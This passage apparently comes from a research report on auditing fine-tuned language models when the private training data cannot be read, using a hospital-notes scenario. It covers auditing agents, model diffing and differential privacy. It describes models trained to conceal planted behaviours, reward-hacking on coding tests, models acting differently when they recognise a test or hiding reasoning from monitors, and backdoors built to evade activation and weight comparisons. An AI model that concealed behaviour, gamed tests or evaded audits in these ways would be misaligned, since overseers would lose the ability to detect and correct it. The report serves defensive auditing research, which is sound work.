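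The noise is a serious obstacle for hospitals. In the usual method, the server shortens any update longer than a limit $C$, adds up the updates, adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and divides by the number of clients $m$. The noise in the average therefore has standard deviation $\sigma C / m$. With the same $\sigma$ and $C$, it is 2,500 times as large for four hospitals as for 10,000 phones, and would probably obscure anything the model could learn from the hospitals' updates.

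Xie and colleagues assume a server that can be trusted to limit the size of clients' updates. With secure aggregation, the server can't see individual updates, so clients have to limit their own, and a dishonest client won't. Requiring clients to prove that their updates are within the limit could close this gap, as could a trusted execution environment (TEE).

Hospital projects can avoid most of the noise that differential privacy adds by protecting individual notes instead of whole hospitals, but then the limit on a hospital's influence weakens with every note it plants. If hospital A plants 500 notes at $\varepsilon = 1$, they can change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to $e^{500}$, which is effectively no limit. Lowering that factor to 2.7, as hospital-level protection would at $\varepsilon = 1$, would require $\varepsilon = 0.002$ per note. An auditor told that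 a model was trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ should ask whether that figure applies to a hospital or to a single note.

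## Testing the finished model's behaviour

Poisoned notes do harm only by changing what the finished model does, so an auditor can look for the change by questioning the model. This requires only black-box access, whichever of the three ways of training the developer used. Choosing the questions is the hard part, because the auditor has no dataset to draw them from and has to work out who could have changed the model, and how.

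### Choosing the questions

The auditor starts by listing dispositions that the data holders could have had a reason to instil, or could have instilled by accident. For the hospitals, the list might begin like this:

| Possible source | Disposition | Where it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Employee paid by a drug maker | Prefers the maker's painkiller | Plans for patients in pain, perhaps only at some clinics |
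| Hospital that wants more patients | Recommends its own specialists | Questions about referrals |
| Hospital that wants to save money | Puts off expensive scans | Patients with poor insurance |
| Notes drafted by an AI system | Agrees with whatever the doctor suggests | Requests that contain a doctor's mistake |
| Old records | Recommends outdated doses | Drugs whose guidelines have changed |

No such list is complete, so the auditor also needs prompts that cover many situations and kinds of user without targeting a particular suspicion. If each prompt combines five features (the user's job, the hospital, the patient's age, the complaint and the writing style), with ten options for each, there are 100,000 possible combinations. In 500 random prompts, each option appears about 50 times and each pair of options about five times, but a particular combination of three options has only a 39 percent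 chance of appearing. A few hundred varied prompts will therefore cover most conditions that involve one or two features but miss most that involve three or more.

The auditor gives every prompt to both the finished model and the reference model. Many answers will differ because fine-tuning on hospital notes is supposed to change treatment plans. Some would differ even if the two models were identical, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

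In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compares two sets of answers from the same model. These should not differ, so any difference he measures is noise. He then fine-tunes copies of the model on data with a known share of harmful advice to find the smallest change the test can detect. When the test detects no change, he calculates how large a change it could have missed. An auditor could calibrate a test in the same way by fine-tuning copies of the reference model on artificial notes that favour one painkiller to varying degrees.

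Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model rather than from the AI judge that scored the answers. More questions therefore helped more than a better judge would have, and an auditor should budget for them first. Kaplan also found, in a preliminary run, that the overall score across seven dispositions did not change even though some of the individual scores did, so the auditor should score each disposition on the list separately.

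The differences suggest hypotheses, for example that the model names one painkiller more often when the user is an emergency doctor. Some differences will be due to chance. An auditor who compares 200 drugs at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about ten to look suspicious even if the model is harmless, so each hypothesis should be tested on new prompts. If the auditor has found the right condition, this takes few prompts. About 20 per model are enough to detect a rise from 10 to 60 percent, while detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent takes 700.

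### An agent that has to find one hidden behaviour

AI agents can carry out such an investigation on their own. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent does this without seeing any training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, into 56 test models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or withholding information that someone could use to harm animals. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the behaviour.

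The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the test model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 settings, one with chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. They ran each setting 16 times on every model, for 11,648 runs in total.

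When Sheshadri and colleagues published their first results in March 2026, the agent succeeded about 37 percent of the time with chat alone and more than 50 percent with the best tools. They later found a fault in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The corrected figures are similar:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
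| Prefills, user messages or text completions, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Many varied prefills | 51.6% |
| Many varied user messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

With a prefill, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. With user messages, the model writes what the user would say next instead of replying. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. These techniques helped a great deal when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, ran them all and returned the results, but none helped when the agent had to write each input itself.

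Petri's results illustrate how much an audit depends on the list of questions. Its 106 standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage, which few of these models were inclined to do. When given those results, the agent detected the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it detected the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs, down from 60. A standard set of scenarios can supplement the list of dispositions but shouldn't replace it.

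The agent's 35.5 percent and the 1.4 percent that Egler and colleagues' agent managed with questions alone measure different things. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the agent cannot be penalised for suspecting a harmless model, and it gets ten guesses. Egler and colleagues calculated their figure allowing almost no false alarms.

### Why the training method matters

Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They trained others on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents describe the model's own behaviour, so a model trained on them can repeat those descriptions when it continues a text. Before any training in concealment, the models trained on documents confessed in response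 to about 51 percent of test prompts, and the models trained on conversations did so in response to about 9 percent.

The training in concealment also came in two versions. In the weaker one, the models learned from answers with the confession edited out. The stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

Varied text completions exposed 86.6 percent of the document-trained models with weak concealment and 82.6 percent of those with strong concealment. The overall rate was 58.0 percent and all four groups are the same size, so the rate for conversation-trained models was only about 31 percent. For conversation-trained models with strong concealment, the average over all settings was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

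Hospital A's invented notes are examples of a behaviour without describing it, so they are closer to the harder group. But an employee who can only add notes cannot easily train the model not to confess.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had weak concealment. On these, the five tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with weak concealment, and they lowered success by about 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with strong concealment. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and in 14 with a tool that describes the internal activity in ordinary language. Varied prefills and varied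 text completions each reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

### A model that gave away its own condition

One test model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely noticed this through chat alone, because it had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped.

The agent then got the tool that makes the model write user messages. Several of the invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent took this as a clue, asked for feedback both as an Anthropic researcher and as staff of other AI companies, and saw that the feedback differed. Where concealment was weak, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. The second result is surprising because Sheshadri and colleagues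 had trained that model only on the assistant's messages in the conversations, not the users'.

An auditor could have the hospital model write patient notes and count which phrases appear more often than in the reference model's notes. If 500 of the project's 20,000 notes contained "seen at the morning clinic", and the model reproduced that share, the phrase would appear two or three times in 100 generated notes. If only 250 notes in a million were poisoned, the auditor would need about 12,000 generated notes, as many as a person sampling the real data would need. A program can do the counting, but a phrase that appears once in 12,000 notes will not stand out. The generated notes might also repeat details of real patients, so the hospitals may insist that the counting take place inside a TEE.

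### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having another model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test gave the agent little help, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could request text completions one at a time, it never did. With prefills, it tended to supply words the model would probably have said anyway. This is why generating many inputs automatically made such a difference.

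Some tools gave the agent false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. When the agent had Petri's results, it asked the model questions roughly a third as often as usual. In half of these runs, it tested ideas from Petri that it would almost never have had otherwise, such as that the model wished to preserve itself.

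At other times the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returns the answers needed to pass the tests. A white-box tool revealed the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

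Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and a stronger agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Auditors can also avoid some of them by running every tool in bulk by default, having one agent write down hypotheses from the output, and having another audit the model without seeing that output. A hospital's doctors should read some of the output too, since a general auditor may not recognise an odd treatment plan.

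### Conditions that never come up

If a model misbehaves only under a certain condition, testing will not reveal the misbehaviour unless a prompt meets that condition. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing out the habit without meeting that condition, and collected 100 answers from each model for each method. The models with the habit showed it no more often than those without it.

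They then fine-tuned both models in each pair on 450 blatant examples of the habit, with no mention of the condition, while allowing only a small, random share of the parameters to change. A model that already has the habit under some condition should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that has to learn it from nothing. Kane and colleagues measure this with

$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

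where $e$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after fine-tuning, $M_p$ the model in which a share $p$ of the trainable parameters could change, and $M_1$ the model in which all of them could. With 5 percent of the parameters, the model with the habit showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. Much smaller shares taught neither model anything, and with all the parameters both learned the behaviour.

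The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. At 5 percent of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search of prompts had never found in the model. On seven AuditBench models, the method worked even with examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour.

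The auditor therefore has to guess the behaviour but not the condition. For the hospital model, the auditor would write a few hundred treatment plans that name the painkiller but contain no trigger. A comparison with the reference model could mislead, because a model that has already learned to write hospital notes may pick up any habit in them faster. A safer test would be to repeat the fine-tuning with several other drugs and see whether the model learns one preference unusually easily. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is still uncertain.

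An auditor can use this method only if they already suspect the behaviour. Searching for the exact trigger requires different methods.

### Changes that reasoning hides

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can hide a change in the model from an auditor who looks only at the answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5, a reasoning model with 9 billion parameters, on medical advice. The model's answers to questions about self-interest and oversight were no different from those of a copy trained entirely on correct advice when 75 percent of the advice was subtly harmful, but they did differ at 90 percent.

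With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour changed steadily as the harmful share of its training data grew. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of this change, and even meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide some of it. The model's reasoning was about as harmless as its answers, so it wasn't writing out bad intentions and then covering them with a good answer.

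Users often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. If a hospital did this after the audit, the model could behave noticeably differently from how it did in the auditor's tests, so the auditor should run every test with full reasoning and with reasoning shortened or switched off. Kaplan's result comes from one small reasoning model, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Models that recognise a test

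A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The UK AI Security Institute found that in one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the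 properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it had acted on it. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the conversations, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse, an omission cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

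A small experiment suggests a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude models a task that invites cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, and in 7 percent after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

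An auditor can easily copy this design by running the same prompts with and without a sentence that announces a test. Comparing the answers gives a rough idea of how much the model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. Matching answers are only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test in both cases.

Checking the model's reasoning for remarks about tests doesn't establish whether it can distinguish them from real use either. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though it had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. A model may also distinguish tests from real use without ever mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers that read models' internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones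 with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models studied. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access.

For a medical model, a mismatch between tests and real use may be a bigger problem than the model deliberately behaving well during tests. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, typing errors and half-finished sentences. If hospital A's invented notes look like this and the auditor's test notes are tidy, the model might show its preference only when given real notes, even without detecting that it is being tested. The hospitals could help by running the auditor's questions on real notes inside a TEE and releasing only the counts, such as how often each model names each drug.

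### From one planted behaviour to a private corpus

Most of the differences between AuditBench and an audit of a model trained on a large private corpus make the benchmark easier. Each of its models has one planted behaviour, and the agent knows there is something to find. A hospital model might have no planted behaviours, or several from different contributors, and an auditor who finds one cannot know whether to keep looking.

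The planted behaviours are also strong. For the conversation-trained models, half of the training examples showed the behaviour, compared with 2.5 percent of the notes in the hospital example. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning may make a model easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. Training on a large corpus also changes a model in thousands of harmless ways, and the auditor has to sort through them all.

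An accidental error in AuditBench's training data provides a more realistic example. About 11 percent of the training pairs in one step ended with a user's message where the assistant's should have been, and the affected models learned to add invented user replies to their own answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having a model search the audit transcripts for any odd behaviour other than the planted one. The invented replies appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts. The researchers then read the training data, found the cause and corrected it. An auditor of a hospital model could run the same search but couldn't read the training data to find the cause.

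In other respects the benchmark is harder than a hospital audit. The agent ran on a small model and had no reference model to compare answers with, and all 56 test models had been trained in concealment. It is therefore hard to say whether 35 to 58 percent is too high or too low for a given private corpus, though it is probably much too high for a faint preference that appears only under an unusual condition.

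A hospital project could get a better estimate by running its own version of the game. The developer would fine-tune several copies of the reference model on artificial notes. For some copies, a realistic 1 or 2 percent of the notes would contain a planted preference, and the other copies would be harmless. The auditors would investigate all the copies without knowing which were which. Including harmless copies would let the project measure a false positive rate, which AuditBench does not provide.

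## Comparing the model with its earlier version

An auditor who questions a model needs some idea of what to look for, which would normally come from the training data. Without that data, the auditor can use model diffing, which compares the model with its earlier version (the reference model). Training on hospital notes, for example, changes a model's weights and therefore its internal activity, and an auditor can often infer from those changes what the notes were about. This makes model diffing the closest substitute for reading the data. It requires only the two models and some ordinary text.

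### The Activation Difference Lens

Each layer of a language model produces an activation, a list of a thousand or more numbers, for every token the model processes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on one subject shifts these numbers even when the model processes text about something else. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), turns the shift into words.

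1. Run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts, such as random web pages.
2. For each of the first five tokens of a text, take the activation in the middle layer of each model and subtract the reference model's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each average into words.
5. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and read what it writes. This is called steering.

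The average for position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{ref}}(x_i)\right)$$

where $x_i$ is one of the $N = 10{,}000$ texts, and $h_j^{\text{ft}}$ and $h_j^{\text{ref}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned model and the reference model. Averaging removes whatever depends on the individual text. If one of the numbers varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 texts varies by only about 0.01, so even a constant shift of 0.1 stands out.

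Two methods translate the average into tokens. The logit lens treats it as the output of the model's last layer and finds the tokens it would make most likely. Patchscope inserts it at the end of a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow. The model continues the pattern, so it tends to output a word that matches the inserted activation.

In one example, Minder and colleagues used a small Gemma model trained on invented documents with false facts about baking cakes. On unrelated web text, Patchscope ranked "Culinary" first, with probability 0.52, and the top tokens also included the Korean words for "art" and "science". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model produced a text titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". From such results, an AI agent concluded that the training had covered technical instructions for cooking.

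The full experiment had 33 test models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, and six kept a word secret in a guessing game. One had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers, through subliminal learning. An agent running on GPT-5 tried to work out the aim of each model's training, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad aim, and higher grades required specific details.

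| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and five questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

With ADL, the agent was more than twice as likely to find the broad aim and about 30 times as likely to find the details. The second figure is rough because the agent almost never found the details without it.

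The agent also identified the model's love of cats from the ADL results alone. Reading the lists in the training data reveals nothing, so comparing the models worked better than reading the data in this case, but there was only one such model.

### What mixed data does to the signal

The signal is strong in these models because all the fine-tuning documents share a topic. A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking can predict them slightly better by assigning baking words higher probability from the first token, and it then assigns them higher probability in other text too. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the reference model's component. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

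If this explanation is right, unrelated training data should weaken the signal, and it does. The researchers added ordinary web text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the signal considerably. In one small Llama model the signal disappeared, although that model also learned the false facts less well. With 40,000 web texts, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant produced little or no signal.

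This seriously limits audits of private data, since large private corpora are mixed. The hospital project has 39 real notes for every invented one, whereas Minder and colleagues tested at most two web texts for every false document. Also, because all 20,000 texts are hospital notes, ADL would probably return words like "patient" and "dose", and the auditor would learn nothing new from them.

A closer reference model might help. The hospitals could train a second model without hospital A's data and compare it with the first. Both would have learned to write hospital notes, so most of that change would cancel out, and the remaining difference would come largely from A's data. Leaving out each of four hospitals in turn would take four extra training runs. But if hospital A treats children, its honest notes would also produce a large difference.

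The choice of reference model mattered less in the experiments with narrow training data. For five sets of false facts, Minder and colleagues used the raw model from before chat training as the reference instead of the chat model. The comparison then also covered the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades hardly changed. A faint preference for one painkiller would be much harder to detect than false facts among so many other changes.

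### Comparing the models' predictions

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a method that copes better with mixed data. It compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, called logits. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the model's score for $v$. The method goes through the first 30 positions of 1,000 general texts and notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these 30,000 lists.

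A score can rise a lot without visibly changing what the model writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the painkiller's name in unrelated text from one in ten million to one in 100,000. An auditor could read thousands of generated words without seeing the name. The hundredfold increase would still raise the name's score by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which could put it among the top 100.

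Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio that Kocher and colleagues tried, from no web text to two web texts for every fine-tuning document. An agent given these tokens also described the training more accurately.

A harder test used a model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining still found words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

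The choice of text affects what the method finds. On Spanish text, it found the names of colours, which matched a false belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor of the hospital model should therefore run the comparison on artificial patient notes as well as web pages, and perhaps separately for each kind of clinic.

An outside auditor can use the method without access to the weights if the developer supplies the scores for the whole vocabulary, not only the model's answers.

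### Reading the weights, and hiding from the comparison

An auditor with both sets of weights can also compare them without running either model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract each weight matrix of the reference model from the matching one in the fine-tuned model and split the result into simple parts:

$$W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{ref}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

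Each part has a pattern of activity $v_i$ that triggers it, a direction $u_i$ that it adds to the model's activations, and a strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers translate the directions of the strongest parts into tokens. The logit lens can do this, but it ignores how later layers change a direction, so the researchers also use a refined lens that estimates those changes.

One test model mentioned whales in 94 percent of its answers when the prompt contained a trigger, and in none without it. A second version was penalized during training whenever it gave whale words a noticeable probability without the trigger. The table shows the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 tokens.

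| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, with the logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | about 8,600 |
| Weights, with the logit lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, with the refined lens | 1 | 1 |

ADL and Diff Mining detect a backdoor by the faint trace it leaves on ordinary text, so they fail when an attacker trains the model to remove that trace. An auditor can still detect the backdoor from the weights. With the refined lens, a word naming the behaviour was among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

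Attackers can also defeat the comparison of weights by reordering a layer's internal units, which makes nearly every weight look different without changing the model's behaviour. Or they can train only the matrices that read the model's activations, not those that write to them. ADL and Diff Mining still work in both cases. No single method resisted all of these attacks, so an auditor should compare both the models' weights and their behaviour on ordinary text.

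An employee who can only add notes can't do any of this, but a dishonest owner who trains a whole expert for a FlexOlmo model could do all of it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, but a real auditor has to notice it in the list. This would be easy for the ordinary whale backdoor, because "whale" came just before "the" and "for". The name of a painkiller would be harder to spot among other medical words.

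The researchers also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made a model stop refusing harmful requests. In the version trained with LoRA, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked as high in the harmless control as in the backdoored model. Those words were evidence that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, not that the model contained a backdoor. Similarly, a painkiller might rank near the top of the hospital model's list only because many patients were taking it.

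*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods on the AuditBench models. One keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference, which seems to isolate the planted behaviour. It did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models trained on example conversations. Hospital A's invented notes are more like the example conversations, so the method may not help much there.

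The other method exaggerates the difference between the two models' scores while generating text. It performed about as well, and it can use a model with a safety prompt in place of the original reference model. That might help when a developer has no earlier version to compare with.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the two models neuron by neuron and reports that this also helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

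### Models that describe the change in words

Auditors have to interpret lists of words themselves. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to describe their own changes, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning.

The researchers first fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known topic. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that works on top of any of these copies and makes it answer questions about its training correctly. Formally, they looked for the adapter $A$ that minimises

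$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is copy $i$ with the adapter added, $q_i$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and $y_i$ is the right answer. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on a copy whose topic nobody has told it.

In the main test, each copy kept bringing up a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a certain three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, its answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. The copies' own answers without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not used in its training.

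The method had two weaknesses. A version trained to report the trigger code instead of the topic got none of 100 codes right on any of the five models tested, no better than guessing. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 when asked to summarise news stories that a model had learned.

For the hospital project, the developer could train thousands of copies of the model on artificial notes, giving each copy a preference for a different drug. The resulting adapter might then identify the painkiller, but it would probably miss a tendency to put off expensive scans. Each copy in the experiment also had just one change, while a model trained on 20,000 real notes has many.

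An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about that model's activations. The auditor inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, which word the model is hiding. An oracle of this kind was one of the better white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent.

Oracles can have blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made 20 models that each hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They trained some oracles on activations from the original model and others on activations from the models with a secret word. They expected each oracle to work best on the model it had trained on. The table shows how often the oracles named the secret word of models trained only to give clues to it.

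| Source of the oracle's training activations | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% |

A simple probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's activations, but the oracle did not include it in its answer. One plausible reason is that a word present in every training example does not help answer any particular question, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

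An auditor should therefore train the oracle on the reference model. If a preference for one painkiller affects much of the hospital model's activity, an oracle trained on that model might learn to omit the preference the auditor is looking for. The experiment used only five words and one base model, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need questions or correct answers. It trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the description must have preserved its content. Auditing agents with this tool could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, even without its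 training data. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can still be wrong.

Anthropic, where this tool was developed, already bases some of its monitoring on such methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted towards work that can improve safety soon, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so an auditor should treat a description as a suggestion of what to test.

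### When the audit reveals the data

The better these methods work, the more they conflict with the promise that nobody will read the data. The steered models in the ADL experiments wrote text very similar to their training data. In their second test, Goel and colleagues trained each model on 100 news stories that shared a headline but never stated it, and the adapter reconstructed the headline. If a model were trained on many notes about a well-known patient, the same method might produce a one-line summary of that patient's illness.

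Training a second model without hospital A creates a similar problem, because comparing the two models is meant to reveal what hospital A contributed, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

The hospitals could forbid the audit, but that would not remove the information. Anyone with both models can make the comparison, and the developer usually has both, so a ban would mainly stop honest auditors. The hospitals still have good reason to object to the audit, because a report in plain language is far easier to pass on than billions of weights.

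The simplest compromise is to limit which words an auditor may see. A program could run Diff Mining and release only words from a public list of drugs and procedures, which would let the painkiller appear while keeping patients' names hidden. The hospitals might also leave out drugs for very rare diseases, which could identify a single person. The list would also exclude most trigger phrases, but once the auditor knew the drug, other tests could look for the triggering condition. A doctor who is bound by confidentiality and doesn't work for hospital A could read the withheld words.

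**A privacy budget.** If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers anything that anyone later computes from the model, including the results of an audit. It limits what the audit can detect, too. For any test of whether a contributor supplied poisoned data,

$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

Suppose the guarantee protects whole hospitals at $\varepsilon = 1$. A test with a 1 percent false positive rate could then detect poisoning by hospital A at most about 2.7 percent of the time. The guarantee would limit the harm A could do, but it would also make an investigation of A almost pointless.

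Protecting individual notes works better here. At $\varepsilon = 1$ per note, a test for any single note has the same 2.7 percent limit, but a pattern across 500 invented notes is still detectable. Such protection does not stop poisoning for the same reason. Real patients often have several notes, though. For a patient with ten notes, $\varepsilon$ rises to 10 and the guarantee becomes very weak, so the developer should set $\varepsilon$ per patient.

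If the developer trained without differential privacy, the auditor could add it to the comparison. The hospitals would divide their patients into 50 groups and train a separate model on each. The auditor would ask in how many of the 50 comparisons the painkiller ranked among the top 100 words, and a program would add random noise to the count. Since each patient affects only one model, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough for $\varepsilon = 1$. A count of 40 would still be easy to tell from a count of 3. Each question adds 1 to $\varepsilon$, so ten such questions would bring the total to $\varepsilon = 10$.

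Each group would have only 400 notes, and the ten or so invented ones among them are probably too few to teach a model the preference. With five groups, each would have about 100 invented notes, but the noise would then be large compared with a count that can't exceed five.

The most restrictive option is to run the comparison in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and release only a signed yes or no, much as Attestable Audits does with test scores. An outside auditor would see neither the weights nor any words from the notes. This option requires a score that can separate harmful changes from harmless ones without anyone interpreting the changes.

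Current scores for weight changes do not detect backdoors well enough for an audit. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes one such score, TRACE. Its AUROC for backdoors was 0.232, well below chance, and rose to 0.721 when the researchers added a reference for backdoored models. If the scores of harmful and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.721 would catch about a fifth of the harmful models while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones.

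A verdict without details also contains no specific claim that the auditor could test or an accused hospital could answer. An auditing agent inside the TEE could instead read the full word lists and release a short finding in approved terms, such as "favours one painkiller in emergency cases", which the auditor could then check outside the TEE.

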